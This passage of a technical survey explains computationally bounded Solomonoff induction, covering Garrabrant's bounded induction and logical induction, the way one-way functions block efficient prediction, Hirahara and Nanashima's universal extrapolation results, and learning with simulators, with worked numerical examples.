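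Vovk proved that if α grows like log n and γ is polynomial, and both are easy to compute, some polynomial-time predictor learns every source in the class. The logarithm keeps the number of candidates manageable. If α(n) is 2 log₂ n, a reasoner with 1,000 bits of data has only about a million program beginnings to consider, compared with $2^{1000}$ if α(n) were n. But under the logarithmic limit, a 40-bit program is too long to consider until about a million bits of data have arrived.

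Filan and colleagues object that the choice of α and γ is arbitrary, since the predictor misses some sources that take polynomial time but more than γ(n) steps. S_Kt requires no such choice, but nobody can compute it in polynomial time. The objection seems less serious for a reasoner with a fixed budget, because the budget already limits how long the reasoner can run each program.

### Bounded Solomonoff induction

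The mathematician Scott Garrabrant studied a version of this problem that he called bounded Solomonoff induction. In this version, an environment E is a program that takes a number n and outputs a bit, E(n). The predictor knows the code of E but usually has too little time to run it, so it has to estimate the probability that E(n) is 1.

For a fast-growing function A(n), the predictor may take on the order of A(n)² steps, and it is compared with machines that take on the order of A(n). In Garrabrant's proposals, the predictor samples and simulates such machines. It has time to run about A(n) of them for A(n) steps each, so the number of machines and the length of each run can grow together. If each draw selects a particular L-bit machine with probability $2^{-L}$, the sample will probably include that machine once A(n) is well above $2^L$.

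Garrabrant distinguished three levels of difficulty.

| Level | How long E takes | What the predictor can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most A(n+1) steps for E(n) | All the earlier bits |
| 2 | Always finishes, with no fixed limit | Earlier bits, some of which arrive very late |
| 3 | May never finish for some n | Only the bits for which E finishes |

At the first level, A must grow so fast that A(n+1) is far larger than A(n)². For example, if A(n) = $2^{3^n}$, the predictor has about $2^{54}$ steps at n = 3. That is enough to calculate E(2), which takes at most $2^{27}$ steps, but E(3) may take up to $2^{81}$. The predictor can therefore calculate the earlier bits but has to guess the next one, as in ordinary prediction. Garrabrant considered this level almost completely solved.

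Late results make the second level much harder, and he reported that one of the most valuable properties available at the first level is provably impossible at the second. A fixed delay is manageable. If each bit becomes known only after nine further forecasts, the reasoner can divide the rounds among ten predictors, each forecasting every tenth round. Each predictor then knows all its own earlier results before it forecasts again, and the total regret is at most ten times the usual bound, or 139 instead of 13.9 for a 20-bit program. If the delays grow without limit, so does this factor, and the bound becomes useless.

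The third level includes mathematics. E can output 1 if the n-th mathematical statement in a list is provable, output 0 if it is disprovable, and run forever if it is neither. The predictor then estimates the probability that the statement is true.

### Logical induction

In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues published a solution for mathematical statements, called logical induction, that treats probabilities as market prices. A share in the sentence "program p outputs a 1 next" pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so its price represents the sentence's probability. The only requirement is that no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

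Garrabrant and colleagues built an algorithm that meets this condition. Roughly, it simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and sets prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit whatever turns out to be true.

Under this condition, the price of every sentence settles at a limit, which is 1 for provable sentences and 0 for disprovable ones. If an efficient program lists an endless series of provable sentences, their prices at the time of listing approach 1, even if finding the proofs would take far longer. Otherwise, a trader could profit without limit by buying each sentence on the list. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in some distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 1/10. The limiting prices also give every string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the weight that a universal prior such as M gives it.

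None of this shows how good the prices will be by a deadline. The condition only rules out unlimited profits, so an algorithm could set arbitrary prices for a million days, then switch to good ones, and still satisfy it. Also, no computable rule can determine when a price is close to its limit. If one could, a program could wait until the rule indicated that a sentence's price was within 0.1 of its limit, then answer "provable" if the price was above one half and "disprovable" otherwise. The program would always give an answer, and it would be right about every sentence that is provable or disprovable, but a standard theorem of logic rules out such a program.

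### When a short, fast program is hard to find

The fixed-class predictor runs every program up to a length limit, so its running time doubles with each extra bit of length. A better method might find the right program without trying them all. Whether this is possible in general depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product.

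Cryptographers can convert any one-way function into a family of pseudorandom functions. Each function in the family has a secret key, and no efficient observer without the key can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. Suppose a source picks a random 200-bit key and writes the outputs for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the rest of its program takes 100 bits, Solomonoff's prior has a total log loss of at most 300 ln 2, about 208. A predictor that treats a million such bits as coin flips has a log loss of about 693,000.

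An efficient predictor can do hardly any better than guessing on pseudorandom data. If one did better, counting its correct predictions would distinguish the data from real coin flips, which no efficient test can do. On real coin flips, no predictor is right more than half the time on average. Trying every key would mean testing $2^{200}$ candidates, or about $10^{60}$.

Generating a sequence built against a particular predictor has to take more time than running that predictor. A pseudorandom source can run in much less time than the predictor and still, for nearly every key, defeat all efficient predictors that don't have the key. Running each program for longer doesn't help, because the right program is already fast and the only difficulty is finding it among so many others.

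Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although most of cryptography relies on them. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, show that for a broad class of sources they are the only obstacle. In this class, an efficient random process chooses a hidden starting state of s bits, and an efficient program then produces data and updates the state. An efficient algorithm can learn every such source if and only if one-way functions don't exist. (The exact theorem concerns a slightly weaker type of one-way function, which may be hard to invert only for infinitely many input lengths.)

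The number of observations needed is at most of order

$$\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2\,\delta},$$

where ε is the largest error allowed in the probability of any event and δ is the fraction of rounds in which the forecast may fail. With a state of 100 bits and both tolerances at 0.1, this is about 100,000, apart from a constant factor. An earlier method by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum needed about 100 million. It also had to know the programs that chose and updated the hidden state.

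The title refers to Pessiland, the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which many problems are hard on typical instances but secure cryptography is impossible. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest renaming it Learnabilica because learning would be easy there.

### What if description lengths were easy to estimate?

The 2023 theorem allows failures on hidden states that the random process rarely chooses. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) covers every possible source, but it makes the stronger assumption that an efficient randomised algorithm can take any string x of n bits and any time limit t and return an estimate between two description lengths. The lower is K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, however slowly it runs. The upper is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps,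 plus a term of order log n.

Under this assumption, a single predictor can learn any sequence that a randomised program of s bits generates within t steps. The predictor must be given s and t, and its running time is polynomial in t. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result because the predictor may take more than t steps, so a sequence built to make it fail is outside the class it has to learn.

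The assumption is probably false, because it would mean that one-way functions do not exist. The estimating algorithm would distinguish pseudorandom data, which have a short description that runs quickly, from typical coin flips, which have no short description. It would therefore break every pseudorandom function. The theorem is still useful because it identifies a single task, estimating description length, that would be enough for efficient prediction.

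### Sampling from the past

The method uses the time-bounded universal distribution. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* defines $Q_t(x)$ as the probability that a universal machine outputs x when it runs a program of t random bits for t steps. This is Solomonoff's prior with program length and running time both limited to t. By the usual argument for mixtures, its regret is at most of order s against any source with an s-bit program that fits within the limit.

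To draw a sample from $Q_t$, a reasoner only has to flip $t$ coins and run the machine. But to make a forecast, it needs a sample that begins with the data already observed, and such samples may be extremely rare. If the data come from a 20-bit program that always writes the same sequence, a reasoner that keeps drawing until a sample fits needs up to about a million draws. With a 200-bit program, it may need $2^{200}$.

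Finding random bits that make the machine output the data is the same as inverting the function from programs to outputs. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm could do this for most outputs. Impagliazzo and Levin suggested this idea in 1990 and called it universal extrapolation.

The outputs for which it is slow have a large computational depth, defined as

$$\text{cd}^t(x) = -\log_2 Q_t(x) - K(x).$$

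If a random program outputs x, the probability that it does so within t steps is roughly $2^{-\text{cd}^t(x)}$, where $\text{cd}^t(x)$ is the computational depth of x. Universal extrapolation takes time that grows exponentially with this depth.

A record of 1,000 coin flips has almost no depth, because its shortest description is about 1,000 bits long with or without the time limit. Someone could produce deep data by running a 20-bit program for years and using the last 200 bits of its output as the key for a fast source. With no time limit, a description of the data needs only about 20 bits for the key, but one that must generate the data within t steps has to include all 200. The depth is then about 180 bits, and direct extrapolation could take on the order of $2^{180}$ steps.

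Efficient processes seldom produce deep data by chance. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) prove that the probability of a depth greater than k is at most a constant times $t/2^k$. If t is a million, a depth above 40 has a probability of at most about one in a million, ignoring the constant. But the constant depends on the source, and for some sources with s-bit programs the depth can be as large as order s. A predictor that must work for every source has to handle these cases.

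### Old data as advice, recent data as context

Hirahara and Nanashima reduce the depth by dividing the data into blocks. When they forecast the next symbol in a block, they let the random programs read the earlier blocks as advice. The beginning of the current block serves as context, and a program's continuation counts only if its output first reproduces that context.

In the example with the 200-bit key, a program no longer has to contain the key, because it can recover what it needs from the advice. If description lengths are easy to estimate, it can do this quickly. The current block then has a short, fast description, so its depth is small.

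By a chain rule, the blocks' depths, each measured given all the earlier blocks, add up to at most the depth of the whole sequence plus a term of order log t for each block. Suppose the whole sequence has depth 180, t is $2^{20}$, and the extra term is exactly log₂ t, or 20 bits per block. With nine blocks, the average depth is at most 180/9 + 20 = 40. Extrapolating a block of average depth then takes about $2^{40}$ steps instead of $2^{180}$.

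Each new block adds a loss of order log t, because the program has to specify how to use the advice. Using all the old data as advice and none as context would therefore not work. If specifying this takes 20 bits and every block contains a single bit, the forecasts are worse than guessing. With blocks of 2,000 bits, it adds only 0.01 bits of loss per forecast. By a standard inequality, the forecast probabilities then differ from the true ones by less than 0.06 on average, provided there are enough blocks to make the loss from learning the source itself negligible.

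The chain rule for time-limited descriptions is unproven. It typically states that the shortest fast description of two strings is nearly as long as the shortest fast descriptions of the first string and of the second given the first, added together. In *Kolmogorov's Approach to P vs. NP*, Kabanets and Kolokolova (2026) call it a hypothesis and report that in the late 1960s Kolmogorov suggested trying to disprove it.

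A one-way function would break the chain rule for fast programs. Let k be a random 200-bit key and f a one-way function that gives every key a different output. About 200 bits describe the pair f(k) and k, because a program can store k and calculate f(k). Describing f(k) alone also takes about 200 bits. Given f(k), a slow program can find k by trying every key, so it needs only a few more bits. A fast program doesn't have time to do this and may need up to 200 more. Describing f(k) and then k with fast programs may take 400 bits in total, while describing them together takes 200. Hirahara and Nanashima can use the chain rule because they prove it under their assumption about estimating description lengths.

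### How much more data does the time limit require?

The table compares the number of observations needed to learn a source with a 100-bit program. The symbols are single bits, and both tolerances are 0.1. The figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Formula | Observations | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any method | $s/\varepsilon^2 + s/\delta$ | 11,000 | Unlimited |
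| Solomonoff induction | $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ | 100,000 | Not computable |
| Time-limited, number of rounds known | $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ | 100,000 | t to a power of order 1/δ |
| Time-limited, number of rounds unknown | $s/(\varepsilon^6\delta^5)$ | $10^{13}$ | Polynomial in t |

The third method needs no more data than Solomonoff induction, but its running time becomes impractical when failures have to be rare. If the exponent is exactly 1/δ and t is a million, it takes about $10^{60}$ steps. The last method keeps the exponent fixed but needs about 100 million times as much data. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* lists as an open problem whether one method can have both the smaller data requirement and the better running time.

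Much of this difficulty comes from dependence between observations. If all samples come independently from the same distribution and many hard problems are easy on typical instances, a learner needs only polynomial time and on the order of $s\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where δ is the probability that learning fails. For the same values, the expression is about 23,000.

Hirahara and Nanashima also prove, without any unproven assumption, that sources are compressible exactly when some efficient algorithm can predict their next bits with small errors in most rounds. To compress a source, they divide N bits into short blocks and encode each one using $Q_t$, with the earlier blocks as advice. The source is compressible in their sense if the average length of the whole code exceeds the source's entropy by at most a small fraction of N. For a million flips of a coin that lands heads 70%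 of the time, the entropy is about 881,000 bits, so with a tolerance of 1% the code could take up to 891,000.

A single family of algorithms is enough for all these sources. Each algorithm has a fixed polynomial time limit and error tolerance, and if any efficient method can predict a source, some algorithm in the family can too. A sequence built to defeat one algorithm may require another with a higher time limit, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the impossibility result. The theorem doesn't determine which time limit a reasoner with a deadline should choose, and Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that the algorithm may be too slow to be practical.

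### Learning with simulators

Some tasks don't require predicting the whole sequence. A doctor, for example, may need to classify each new patient but not predict who will arrive next. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues study this type of task in *Learning with Simulators* (2026). In each of T rounds, the learner sees a data point, predicts its label (0 or 1), and then sees the correct label. The points may depend on one another in any way, but a fixed rule, chosen before the points are drawn, determines the labels.

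The learner has a simulator that generates complete sequences of points from a distribution P, which is close to the true distribution P*. It also has a class of possible labelling rules. The VC dimension d measures the size of this class and is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination. For example, rules that assign the label 1 to numbers above some threshold and 0 to the rest have d = 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never give the smaller of two numbers a 1 and the larger a 0.

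A simple case shows why a simulator helps. There are infinitely many thresholds, but on 1,000 points they produce only 1,001 different sets of labels. A learner that knows the points in advance can predict each label by a majority vote among the sets that fit the labels seen so far. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining sets, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes. If the learner doesn't know the points in advance, every new point could fall in the middle of the remaining range of thresholds, and the learner might never do better than guessing.

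When the true labelling rule is in the class, Voitovych and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is at most of order

$$d\log T + \frac{dT}{N} + d\,D + \frac{T\,D}{\log(1+N/T)},$$

where N is the number of simulated sequences and D is the relative entropy between P* and P. If the simulator is exact, D is zero and the last two terms disappear. With d = 1 and T = N = 1,000, the bound is about 11, apart from a constant factor.

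Errors in the simulator make learning much harder. If D is 2 and the learner draws a million sequences for 1,000 rounds, the last term is about 200. To reduce it to 20, the learner would need about 1,000 × $2^{100}$ sequences. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this trade-off is essentially unavoidable if the learner can only draw complete sequences.

They then use a version of the time-bounded universal distribution as the simulator. This gives one algorithm that learns any class with a fixed VC dimension, whenever a program can sample the process that generates the points within a chosen polynomial time limit. It doesn't need to know which program generates the points, but it needs a subroutine that finds a labelling rule consistent with given examples. The average number of mistakes per round tends to zero, at a rate that depends on the length of the shortest fast program for the process.

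Sampling makes this possible because the learner only has to run random programs to sample from the universal distribution. It never has to calculate the probability of a particular sequence, which would require counting all the random programs that produce it. If one-way functions exist, that counting is hard, and so is continuing a given sequence. The learner can therefore learn to label the points from a pseudorandom source even though it can't predict the next point.

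The guarantee is too weak for a realistic amount of computation. If the process needs a 100-bit program, D may be about 100. With a million rounds and $10^{12}$ simulated sequences, the last term is about five million, which is more than the number of rounds.

The bound is much better if the simulator can continue a sequence from any given beginning. The number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the class is then at most of order

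$$\sqrt{dT(1+D)},$$

which is about 10,000 for d = 1, D = 100 and a million rounds. This result also holds when no rule in the class is entirely correct, a case in which drawing complete sequences can fail even with an exact simulator. Efficient simulators of this kind exist for some processes with a known form, such as systems in which each state is a linear function of the previous one plus random noise.
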